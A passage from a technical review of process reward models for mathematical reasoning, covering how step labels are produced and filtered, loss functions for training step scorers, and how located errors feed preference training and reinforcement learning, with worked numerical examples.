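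### Keeping labels on which two completers agree

A weak completer tends to flag correct steps as wrong, and a strong one tends to miss errors. In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues therefore label each step with both a weak and a strong completer, using eight completions per step, and keep the step only if the two labels agree. They tested several pairs of completers on their 50 problems from PRM800K.

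For yes-or-no labels, their figures also reveal how many steps the filter keeps, which the paper doesn't report. When two completers disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, and the accuracy where they agree is *c*, the share of steps on which they agree is

(a + b − 1) / (2c − 1)

The last column of the table comes from this formula, and all figures are in per cent.

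| Pair of completers | Accuracy of each | Accuracy where they agree | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, both weak | 78.2 and 80.1 | 82.3 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, both strong | 83.4 and 84.7 | 85.6 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, weak and strong | 78.2 and 83.4 | 94.1 | 70 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, weak and strong | 80.1 and 83.4 | 95.2 | 70 |

Adding a second completer similar to the first helps little because the two make many of the same mistakes, whereas a weak and a strong completer make different ones. If the mistakes of a weak and a strong completer were independent, accuracy after filtering would be 94.7 per cent for the first mixed pair and 95.3 per cent for the second, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues measured. Adding a third or fourth completer brought no significant improvement.

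The filter removes 30 per cent of the steps, and these probably include many of the difficult cases, because they are steps that the weak completer can't continue from or the strong one can repair. The step with the first error may be among them. If the weak completer first fails at step 3 and the strong one at step 5, the filter keeps steps 1 and 2 as correct and step 5 as wrong. Steps 3 and 4 have no label, so the developer knows only that the first error is probably somewhere in steps 3 to 5.

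Filtering had a smaller effect on the trained PRM than on the labels. Wang and colleagues had PRMs choose the best of eight solutions to problems with images. A PRM trained on 5,000 filtered samples reached 74.1 per cent on the MathVista benchmark, while one trained on 5,000 random samples reached 73.1. On WeMath, another benchmark, the scores were 45.8 and 45.2.

In a separate comparison, with some improvements to the training, 5,000 filtered samples did about as well as 300,000 unfiltered ones, at 75.2 and 75.5 per cent on MathVista and 46.4 per cent for both on WeMath. Labelling the small set took about a forty-fifth of the computing time because it had 60 times fewer samples, although each sample took about a third more time to label. Random samples did nearly as well as filtered ones at the same size, so much of the large dataset was probably redundant.

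The filter also depends on the strong completer failing sometimes. When Wang and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length and check its own work, more than 98 per cent of steps were labelled correct. Such a completer recovers from almost any mistake, so its hard labels contain very little information. Newer models often reason this way, so the choice of completer matters more now than it did for *Math-Shepherd*.

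### Discounting successes that come from repairs

Another way to deal with repairs, used by Xie and colleagues, is to have a language model check each successful completion for a later step that explicitly corrects the step under test. If there is one, the completion counts as a failure for the step under test. This is a narrower task than judging whether the step is right, which other developers have a language model do to filter labels.

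With seven completers and two sizes of judge, this raised agreement with human labels by 1.4 to 10 percentage points, to at most 71 per cent. The judge can only find repairs that are visible in the text, so a completion that silently ignores the false step and starts again still counts as a success.

Training a PRM on the corrected labels instead of the original ones raised its F1 score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. This score combines how often a PRM finds the first error in a faulty solution with how often it recognises a sound solution.

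Xie and colleagues then used the PRM to correct its own training data. Wherever its prediction differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the prediction, then retrained the model. After several rounds, the score rose to 57.4. They argue that a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a wrong label than from a PRM error, because few wrong labels remain after the first stage. But when they checked against human labels, about 30 per cent were still wrong, which doesn't support that assumption well. The method may still work if the remaining mistakes are irregular enough for the PRM to average them out. It can't correct a mistake that the completer makes consistently, because the PRM will have learned it too.

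### Soft labels and higher thresholds

Soft labels reduce the error from rare lucky successes, but they also depend on how hard the problem is. If one completion in 16 reaches the right answer after a false step, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.06, which is much closer to the correct label of 0. But if a completer solves a problem only 20 per cent of the time, a valid first step gets a soft label of about 0.2.

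The measured effects are neutral or negative. Shao and colleagues found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels. Li and colleagues found soft labels clearly worse at detecting errors, as the F1 scores on VisualProcessBench show:

| Label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, at least 1 success in 16 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Hard, at least 2 successes | 64.3 | 65.3 |
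| Hard, at least 3 successes | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft | 61.5 | 62.2 |

Raising the threshold also made things worse, even though Li and colleagues argue that labels with few successes are the least reliable. They call a "correct" label unreliable if the true success rate is below some minimum. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand and the minimum is 0.2, the true rate has an 88 per cent chance of being below the minimum after one success in 16 attempts, and a 24 per cent chance after four. But valid steps in hard problems can also have low success rates. A stricter threshold removes some lucky successes but also rejects some of these valid steps, and the second effect seems to have been larger in this dataset.

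Ding and colleagues use soft labels only where the hard label is most doubtful. Because the located error is often a little late, they keep the hard label for most steps and soften it for the two steps just before the located error. They also correct for difficulty by dividing the step's success rate by the solve rate of the whole problem:

label = min(success rate after the step / solve rate of the problem, 1)

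Suppose the search places the error at step 7, the completer solves the problem 75 per cent of the time, and three of eight completions succeed after step 6. The label for step 6 is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, while steps 1 to 4 keep the label 1. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.2, a step that leaves the success rate at 0.2 gets a label of 1. Dividing by the solve rate also makes labels from completers of different strengths easier to combine. The solve rate must be accurate, which is one reason for sampling so many solutions to each problem.

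Ding and colleagues report that the ProcessBench score rose from 19.9 to 59.1 with this approach, which used a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters and 6 per cent of the computing that ordinary labelling needs. The overall figure doesn't show how much softening the labels, the division and selecting problems each contributed to the gain.

### Learning how reliable a label is

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (May 2026) uses the count of successes, not just the fraction, to train a PRM that predicts a range of plausible prefix values instead of a single number. For each step, the PRM gives a mean *μ*, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration *κ*, which says how tightly the plausible values cluster around it. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with a standard deviation of

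σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With *μ* = 0.5 and *κ* = 2, the standard deviation is 0.29 and every count from 0 to 16 successes is equally likely. With *κ* = 30, it is 0.09 and counts near eight are much more likely than the extremes. The PRM is trained to give a high probability to the count that the completer produced, so the loss is larger for a confident prediction that is far off than for a vague one. An additional penalty discourages a high concentration when the mean is far from the observed share of successes, and removing it lowered average accuracy by one percentage point in the one model tested.

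The experiments used the same image-based dataset as Li and colleagues, with four base models. When the new PRMs chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with standard PRMs trained on soft labels. But the selection rules differed. The standard PRMs took the solution with the highest average score, while the new ones also subtracted a penalty for each step with a high *σ*, so the gain may come from the rule as well as from better scores.

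In a further test, the PRM also decided when to stop sampling, and all versions used the same scoring formula. The learned uncertainty gave higher accuracy than an uncertainty calculated from a standard PRM's score alone, which suggests that the concentration contains useful information.

The method did little to help find wrong steps. On VisualProcessBench, F1 changed by between −0.6 and +1.2 points. This is expected, because the method models the randomness of a small sample and not the completer's systematic effect on the results. If a strong completer repairs a wrong step in 15 of 16 completions, the PRM will correctly learn that the prefix has a high value and that this estimate is reliable, even though the step is wrong.

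### An audit before training

Since the best repair depends on which mistakes are most common, a developer should check a sample of labels by hand before training on them:

1. Draw about 200 wrong solutions, with a mix of problems that the completer solves rarely, sometimes and usually. Add some solutions in which every step has the label correct.
2. Ask someone who can check the mathematics to mark the first error in each, without seeing the automatic label.
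3. Count how many automatic labels are too early, exact and too late. Calculate the false alarm rate for valid steps and the missed error rate for wrong steps separately, and compare the overall agreement with the result of calling every step correct.
4. Where a label is too early, sample 32 more completions, first from the same completer and then from a stronger one. Successes from the same completer point to bad luck, and successes only from the stronger one point to a completer that is too weak. If both fail, the step probably leads somewhere hard.
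5. Where a label is too late, read the successful completions that start after the true error, and note whether they repaired it, guessed the answer or made a second mistake that cancelled the first.
6. Apply the repair that fits the most common cause, then check a new sample.

If 80 per cent of the labels in a sample of 200 solutions are exact, the margin of error is about six percentage points. That is enough to detect a large improvement, but detecting a repair that gains only two or three points would require a sample several times larger.

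## Training a model to score steps

Once the labels are clean, the developer can train the PRM on them in one of two ways. The first treats every labelled step as a separate example. Branch A of the tank problem then gives three examples: steps 1 and 2 with the label 1, and step 3, "15 + 5 = 20", with the label 0. The second uses matched pairs to train the PRM to score a correct step, such as "15 − 5 = 10", above its wrong counterpart.

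Single labels are easier to collect than pairs, because every step up to the first error gets a label, while a pair also needs a correct step to set against the wrong one. The correct solution provides that step for branch A but not for branch B, whose first four steps are in a different order. For branch B, the step can usually be taken from the completions already sampled, because a successful completion from step 4 probably begins with a valid step, such as "10 + 9 = 19 minutes in all".

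### The loss functions

A loss function measures how badly a PRM's scores fit the labels, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

*Cross-entropy* works on single steps. It converts a step's score *s* into a probability, r = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and compares this with the label *y*:

−y ln r − (1 − y) ln(1 − r)

The label *y* can be hard or soft. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when *r* equals *y*. Some developers use the squared error (r − y)² instead. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests both losses, along with a ranking loss.

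*Pairwise ranking* uses only the difference between the scores of the correct step, s⁺, and the wrong one, s⁻:

−ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

*Max-margin* also uses the difference, but drops to zero once the correct step leads by a margin *m*:

max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

The table gives the three losses for some invented scores, with a margin of 1. The cross-entropy column shows the sum of the losses for the two steps.

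| Score of "15 − 5 = 10" | Score of "15 + 5 = 20" | Cross-entropy | Pairwise ranking | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.15 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.33 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |

The correct step leads by the same amount in the first two rows, so each pair loss is the same in both. Cross-entropy is higher in the first row because the wrong step has a score of 1.5, which corresponds to an 82 per cent probability of being correct. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the pair losses, so a PRM trained only on matched pairs learns which of two candidates is better but has no fixed score that separates valid steps from wrong ones.

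Pairs don't need yes-or-no labels. If completions succeed at a rate of *p* after one step and *q* after another, Luo and colleagues imagine drawing one completion for each, preferring the step whose completion succeeds, and tossing a coin if both succeed or both fail. The first step then wins with probability

(1 + p − q) / 2

For success rates of 7/8 and 3/8 this is 0.75, which serves as the label in a cross-entropy loss on the score difference.

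### Two results that seem to disagree

The table shows two comparisons of these losses. Khalifa and colleagues measured the percentage of GSM8K problems a small model solved when a discriminator chose its steps. Luo's group measured the percentage of single steps in solutions to MATH problems that a PRM classified correctly.

| | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Pairwise ranking | Max-margin |
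|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, problems solved | 16.8 | – | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, steps classified correctly | 63.3 | 70.1 | 64.2 | – |

Khalifa's group concluded that contrastive training matters, while Luo's group used soft labels for its main results. Khalifa's group did not use soft labels, so the only comparison both studies made is between hard labels and pairwise ranking. Ranking did better in both, by 20.8 points in one and 0.9 in the other.

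The different measures explain part of the difference in size. Choosing among candidates after the same prefix requires only ranking them correctly, which the pair losses train a PRM to do. Classifying a single step requires a cut-off, and for a PRM trained on pairs any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Luo and colleagues did not test how well their PRMs ranked candidates, so the one trained on pairs may have been better at ranking than its score of 64.2 suggests. They describe their test set only as small and don't explain how they labelled it. If the labels came from completions, the PRM trained on soft labels had an advantage, because it had learned to predict completion results. In the study of image-based problems, Li's group found soft labels worse than hard ones when measured against human labels.

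None of this explains why cross-entropy did so badly for Khalifa's group. The way their discriminator guides generation offers a partial answer.

### How GRACE guides generation

The method finds steps that are both likely under the language model and correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next step, given that it is correct, is proportional to

p(step | prefix) × p(correct | prefix, step)

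The language model supplies the first factor. Khalifa and colleagues replace the second with e^D, where *D* is the discriminator's score, and take logarithms. A weight β between 0 and 1 then sets how much the discriminator counts:

(1 − β) ln p(step | prefix) + β D

The model samples up to 20 candidate next steps, adds the one with the highest total to the solution, and repeats this until it reaches a final answer.

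Suppose the language model gives "15 + 5 = 20" a probability of 0.30 and "15 − 5 = 10" a probability of 0.05, and the discriminator scores them −0.6 and 0.7. With β at 0.7, the value used on GSM8K, the totals are −0.78 and −0.41. The correct step, "15 − 5 = 10", has the higher total even though the language model gave it one-sixth the probability.

The table shows the share of problems solved, in per cent. MultiArith is a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

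| Method | FLAN-T5-Large, GSM8K | LLaMA-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA-7B, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 26.9 | 12.9 | 54.0 |
| Majority vote | 33.3 | 20.7 | 78.9 |
| Guided | 34.3 | 16.2 | 84.9 |
| Guided, then majority vote | 36.3 | 30.9 | 94.6 |

Among solutions with a correct final answer, guidance also reduced the share with a major mistake from 9.0 to 5.0 per cent. The discriminator had 340 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as LLaMA-7B.

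The last row of the table understates how much compute the method needs. The plain vote used 40 solutions for FLAN-T5, and each guided solution requires about 20 times as much generated text as an ordinary one, so the guided vote used far more text in total. The method also can't produce a correct step if none of the candidates is correct. These models are outdated, but the experiment showed early on that a small step scorer can guide a much larger model.

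The formula also puts the cross-entropy version at a disadvantage. The usual discriminator gives scores from −1 to 1, but for the cross-entropy version the researchers used the probability of correctness, which runs from 0 to 1. With β at 0.7, the usual discriminator can raise a correct step above a wrong one that is up to about 106 times as likely under the language model. With the probability of correctness, that limit falls to about 10. According to the method's own derivation, the formula should use the logarithm of the probability, which has no such limit.

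Even so, a discriminator with too little influence should not lower accuracy. When the language model alone chose among the candidates, it solved 27.5 per cent of the GSM8K test problems. The 16.8 per cent with the cross-entropy discriminator comes from a separate development set, but it is so much lower that the discriminator must often have scored wrong steps above correct ones. The paper doesn't investigate why, so the 20-point gap is weak evidence about cross-entropy in general.

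### When pairs help

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a theoretical reason why neither approach is always better. They assume that a label consists of a part that depends on the candidate, a part that depends only on the context, and noise. For a PRM, the context is the problem and the steps so far, and its difficulty shifts the success rates of all candidates.

Suppose completions for an easy problem succeed 90 per cent of the time after a valid step and 50 per cent after a wrong one, while completions for a hard problem succeed 30 per cent of the time after a valid step and never after a wrong one. The wrong step in the easy problem then has a higher soft label (0.5) than the valid step in the hard one (0.3). Subtracting the labels within each problem removes the effect of difficulty, and the valid step scores higher by 0.4 in the easy problem and 0.3 in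 the hard one.

The difference between two labels also contains the noise of both. With eight completions and a success rate of one half, the standard deviation is 0.18 for one soft label and 0.25 for the difference between two. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of candidate scoring functions, learning from differences removes the error caused by the context. For linear models, the better method depends on how much the context distorts the labels and how well the differences between candidates can be measured. Their proofs cover squared error rather than the ranking losses above, but the trade-off probably applies to those too.

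Experiments that vary only the loss mostly find modest effects. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained an existing PRM further on the same steps with either cross-entropy or a pairwise ranking loss. The original PRM missed 69.3 per cent of wrong steps on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement. Further training reduced this to 67.3 per cent with cross-entropy and 61.8 per cent with pairwise ranking.

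*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) suggests that pairs can be useful for more than ranking candidates. Among the combinations tested, a ranking loss with labels from completions scored highest on ProcessBench, where the PRM must find the first error in a single solution. The advantage didn't carry over to PRMBench. This ranking loss compares steps within the same solution rather than alternatives after the same prefix, which may keep the scores at a more consistent level.

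### Missed errors and the limit on selection

Agrawal and colleagues' full method, PRISM, starts from about 26,000 matched pairs built from the human labels in PRM800K and minimises the pairwise ranking loss. Their argument for concentrating on missed errors is about best-of-*N* selection, where the PRM picks one of *N* complete solutions.

Assume that the PRM either accepts or rejects a solution, and that the selection picks at random among the accepted ones. Let *p* be the share of correct solutions, α the share of wrong solutions it accepts, and β the share of correct ones it rejects. (This β has nothing to do with the weight in GRACE.) If the PRM never rejects a correct solution, then as *N* grows, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

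p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If half the solutions are correct and α is 20 per cent, the chance of success cannot exceed 83 per cent, however many solutions the model writes. If the PRM instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects 20 per cent of the correct ones, eight solutions give a 98 per cent chance of success. Under these assumptions, more samples can make up for false alarms but not for missed errors.

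The claim about false alarms holds only if there are no missed errors at all. When both occur, the limit is

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

If α is 20 per cent and the PRM also rejects half of the correct solutions, the ceiling falls from 83 to 71 per cent. The ceiling depends on how much more often the PRM accepts a correct solution than a wrong one. Real PRMs also give graded scores, so the selection among accepted solutions doesn't have to be random.

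The researchers create more pairs by using a later step of the same solution as the wrong next step for an earlier prefix, which raises the total to about 220,000. They want to teach the PRM that a true statement can come too early, but some of these labels must be wrong. For example, the method could take the net rate from step 3 of the correct tank solution and label it a wrong continuation of step 1, even though this is a valid move, which Branch B makes.

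Training begins with pairs that the current PRM separates clearly, then moves on to closer ones. The researchers drop pairs that the PRM ranks the wrong way round because they consider them too hard for it to learn from reliably. This probably removes some bad labels, but also some of the errors that the PRM most needs to learn to recognise.

On PRMBench, the full method reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent, but raised the share of valid steps it rejected from 4.3 to 12.7 per cent. Valid steps are about six times as common as wrong ones, so the published rates amount to roughly 2,900 fewer missed errors and 6,800 more false alarms. This trade-off can still be worthwhile for selection, because the new PRM accepted valid steps 1.9 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 1.4 times for the original.

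The method was less useful for finding the first error. On ProcessBench, F1 hardly changed on GSM8K and MATH but fell by one to two points on the two Olympiad-level sets. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the new PRM raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K to 42.5 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the original PRM. The gain on MATH500 was only 1.6 points, and accuracy fell slightly on two other sets.

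### Training on the position of the first error

Conditional Reward Modeling, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, uses whole solutions instead of pairs. Its training data are *Math-Shepherd*'s solutions, each with a record of whether the answer is right and, if not, which step is the first wrong one. For every step *t*, the PRM predicts *h(t)*, the probability that this step is the first error if all earlier ones are sound. The probability that a solution of *T* steps contains no error is then

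S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

For a solution with a right answer, the loss is −ln S(T). For a wrong one whose first error is at step *z*, it is the sum of two terms:

−ln[(1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z − 1)) × h(z)]

−ln[1 − S(T)]

Suppose the PRM predicts 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the five steps of branch A. The probability of a first error at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49, so the first term is 0.72. The probability of no error is 0.21, so the second term is 0.23.

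Despite the new notation, the first term equals the ordinary cross-entropy loss on hard labels if the labels stop at the first error. The second term is new but partly redundant, because a solution whose first error is at step 3 necessarily contains an error. In that solution, the second term also pushes up *h* at steps 4 and 5, which the label doesn't cover.

The paper compares several PRMs trained on the same data by using them to choose the best of 128 solutions to MATH500 problems. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, the new method reached 56.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.8 for a ranking loss, 54.6 for cross-entropy and 44.8 for a majority vote. The lead was larger in beam search, where a PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 63.0 per cent with a budget of 100 samples, compared with 58.8 for ranking and 58.0 for cross-entropy.

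Some of this gain may come from how the methods use their scores. The new method rated a complete solution by the product S(T), while the cross-entropy and ranking PRMs used the lowest step score. A fairer test would also rate the cross-entropy PRM's solutions by the product.

The clearest finding is how much the position of the error contributes. The experimenters kept all the right-or-wrong answer labels and varied the share of wrong solutions for which the PRM also learned the position:

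| Wrong solutions with a known error position | Accuracy, best of 8 | Accuracy, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.0 | 38.2 |
| 10 per cent | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| 50 per cent | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| all | 53.0 | 56.6 |

When the PRM was trained without error positions, choosing from more solutions made the results worse, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the PRM scores too highly. Training with half of the positions gave most of the gain. A developer with a limited budget could therefore locate errors in some of the wrong solutions and keep only the answer label for the rest.

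In reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is ln(1 − h(t)), which is never positive, so a model can't increase its total by writing more steps. This may be why training stayed stable without any check of the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 77.8 per cent on MATH500 with this reward. With the cross-entropy and ranking PRMs, it produced long, repetitive solutions and reached 71.6 and 72.0 per cent.

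### Using the size of the gap

A matched pair normally records which step is better but not by how much. *MEDCOAST* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also records the size of the difference. It uses 200 solutions from each of three models for every biomedical question. It groups steps that follow the same prefix and have similar meanings into one node of a tree, where nodes with the same parent are siblings.

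Each node gets a score between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the score is the node's depth divided by the depth of the nearest correct answer below it, or 0 if there is none. For example, a step at depth 3 scores 0.5 if the nearest correct answer below it is at depth 6. Its sibling scores 0.3 if the nearest correct answer below that sibling is at depth 10.

The PRM learns from pairs of siblings. If *g* is the gap between the siblings' labelled scores, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the PRM's scores for the better and worse sibling, the loss is the cross-entropy between σ(s⁺ − s⁻) and the target σ(g). The target is 0.55 for a gap of 0.2 and only 0.73 for the largest possible gap. The loss is lowest when s⁺ − s⁻ equals *g*, so the PRM in effect learns score differences, as in Lee and colleagues' analysis. Training favours pairs with small gaps, which are harder to tell apart.

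These scores measure progress towards an answer, not whether a step is valid. If two steps are both valid, the one on the shorter route gets the higher score. On multiple-choice questions, a single lucky guess further down the tree gives a false step a positive score.

Zhong and colleagues found this loss slightly better than predicting each node's score directly, but they ran each version only once. Tree search with the PRM had mixed results against a majority vote with the same token budget. On multiple-choice questions from the datasets used in training, accuracy rose from 35.9 to 48.3 per cent with Gemma-2-9B and from 54.9 to 57.5 with Qwen3-8B, but fell from 57.3 to 48.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. The PRM has only 149 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run.

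### Which loss for which use

| Use | What the scores have to get right | Loss to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step after one prefix | the order of the candidates | pairwise ranking or max-margin on matched pairs |
| Choosing among complete solutions, or partial ones with different prefixes | a level that is comparable across solutions | cross-entropy up to the first error, with the product as the solution's score |
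| Finding the first wrong step | the cut-off between valid and wrong | cross-entropy on single steps, with a cut-off chosen on human-labelled solutions |
| Predicting whether a solution will succeed | the prefix value | cross-entropy on soft labels |

A developer can also combine the two kinds of loss. PRISM starts from a PRM already trained on single steps, then trains it further on pairs. The first stage uses all the labels and gives the scores a common level, and the second improves the ranking of close alternatives. PRISM's false alarms roughly tripled after the second stage, so the cut-off needs to be checked again at that point.

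With the same data and base model, changing the loss usually moved accuracy by a few points at most. Adding error positions to the training of Conditional Reward Modeling raised accuracy by 18 points, so better labels will probably help more than a more elaborate loss. The final comparison should use the task that the PRM is for, because even the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly can be misleading. Khalifa and colleagues found that it was a worse guide to when to stop training than the held-out loss.

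## Training the reasoning model on the located error

The labels that train a PRM can also train the model that writes the solutions. In preference training, the developer uses the labels to build pairs of better and worse texts from stored solutions and needs no separate scorer. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new solutions, so a PRM or a stronger model has to locate the first error in each incorrect one.

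### Preference pairs with a shared prefix

DPO takes a prompt *x*, a better text y⁺ and a worse text y⁻. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before the training, π₀, and minimises

−ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

This is the pairwise ranking loss again, except that a text's score is now β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "15 − 5 = 10" and halves that of "15 + 5 = 20", the loss falls to 0.63.

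Ordinary DPO for mathematics pairs a complete solution that reaches the right answer with one that reaches a wrong answer. If branch A of the tank problem is the rejected solution and the preferred solution is worded differently throughout, training also makes branch A's two valid opening steps less likely.

Step-Controlled DPO pairs a failed branch with the rest of the correct solution it came from, and computes the loss only on the steps after the branch point. Leaving out the earlier steps doesn't change the loss's value, because both texts share those steps and their terms would cancel anyway. The change from ordinary DPO is in the choice of pairs. Because the error can come late in a branch, the loss also lowers the probability of the valid steps before it, three of them in branch B.

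The experiments date from 2024, and current models are far ahead of the ones used. Lu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO on about the same number of pairs (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, Step-Controlled | MATH, ordinary | MATH, Step-Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, their own fine-tuning | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
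| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

The standard error on the 5,000 MATH test problems is about 0.7 points, so MetaMath's gain of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The first model's gain of 2.0 is more convincing. MathCoder's gain of 2.2 is partly due to a weak baseline, because ordinary DPO had scored 42.9 with fewer pairs and got worse with more.

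### Rejecting only the first wrong step

*SELF-EXPLORE* uses only the first wrong step as the worse text. Hwang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions, then paired correct and incorrect solutions whose wording differed as much as possible. They used completions to rebuild each pair around the first error. For branch A, the prompt would be the problem with steps 1 and 2, the worse text would be "15 + 5 = 20" alone, and the better text would be a full continuation from step 2 that reaches the correct answer.

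They left out the steps after the error because making sound ones less likely, such as branch A's division of 90 by 20, could do harm. To test this choice, they trained DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of pair:

| Better text | Worse text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole right-answer solution | whole wrong-answer solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| successful continuation | first wrong step only | 78.47 | 37.68 |
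| first step of that continuation | first wrong step only | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| successful continuation | first wrong step and all later ones | 75.89 | 36.82 |

All three versions built on the located error did better than whole-solution pairs. Sparing the later steps added 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, though the MATH gain could be due to chance. The matched pairs in the third row suit a discriminator but worked less well here, perhaps because a reasoning model must also learn to finish the solution. The researchers report the best result over several training epochs and learning rates, which makes differences of this size somewhat less certain.

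### What the eightfold figure measures

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) reported that training on similar pairs reached an accuracy for which ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about eight times as many synthetic problems. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on sets of increasing size. They then trained models on per-step pairs for the same problems.

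The figure therefore counts problems with model-written solutions. It leaves out the computing needed to sample failures and test their steps, and it doesn't mean accuracy rose eightfold. With ordinary fine-tuning on *D* problems, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH. Eight times the data then multiplies the error rate by 0.73 on GSM8K and by 0.90 on MATH, so a model that gets half the MATH problems wrong would still get 45 per cent wrong. Training on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer accounted for a factor of two, and adding the failures accounted for the remaining factor of four.

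Pairing whole solutions at random didn't improve on fine-tuning at all, even after the researchers tuned β. They explain the difference with a theorem about pairs that share a prefix. If the better next steps are drawn in a particular way, DPO has the same optimum as a reinforcement learning objective that weights the log-probability of each step by

exp(A / β)

The *advantage*, *A*, is the change in prefix value that the step causes. The theorem doesn't quite describe the main experiments. According to the published algorithm, the better text in those experiments is a complete solution from the dataset, and the worse text is a failed solution cut off after the located step, so the worse text still contains valid opening steps.

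Setlur and colleagues also inserted steps that usually lead to failure into solutions that still reached the right answer. A model trained on these solutions as good examples did worse than the model that had generated them.

A located error can also mark where a model should start a correction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) keeps the wrong step in the prompt and uses a DPO loss to train the model to prefer a correcting step over the next wrong step. After the wrong step "15 + 5 = 20", the preferred step might be "but the leak takes water out, so the rate is 10", and the rejected step might be "90 ÷ 20 = 4.5".

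### Credit in reinforcement learning

Stored pairs show the mistakes of the model that wrote them, and the model changes as it trains. Reinforcement learning uses fresh solutions throughout. In the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage

(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

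A positive advantage makes an attempt's text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so the method can't single out the part of the attempt that caused the result.

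### Rewarding the valid part of a failure

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much valid work this discards. Of 3,000 failed solutions collected during training, 88 per cent contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the valid part averaged 34 per cent of the steps. These figures presumably depend on the PRM that located the errors.

They also tested the model on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. For eight questions, the model failed all 32 initial attempts but could solve them when it continued from the valid prefix of a failed attempt. They conclude that the model often has the knowledge it needs but makes a mistake partway through. However, each question could get 1,024 further attempts, 32 from each of up to 32 prefixes. A model with a success rate of one in 500 would probably fail the first 32 attempts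 and succeed at least once in the next 1,024, even if the prefixes didn't help.

Their method, VPPO, works as follows:

1. The model numbers its steps, and an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores them.
2. In a solution with a wrong answer, the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. The researchers chose this cut-off on ProcessBench.
3. Each token gets a value of 1 in a right solution, 0.5 in the rewarded valid part of a wrong one, and 0 elsewhere.
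4. The advantage is this value minus the group average, which is the mean of the solutions' average token values.

Suppose the group consists of the correct tank solution and branch A, all steps are equally long, and the whole valid part counts. The average token value is 1 for the correct solution and 0.2 for branch A, so the group average is 0.6. The correct solution gets an advantage of +0.4, branch A's valid steps get −0.1, and the rest of branch A gets −0.6. For a model that already follows instructions well, the researchers raise negative advantages in the valid part to zero. If the group instead consists of branches A and B, which both fail, the group average is 0.3. The valid steps then get +0.2 and the others −0.3, whereas with GRPO the model would learn nothing from this group.

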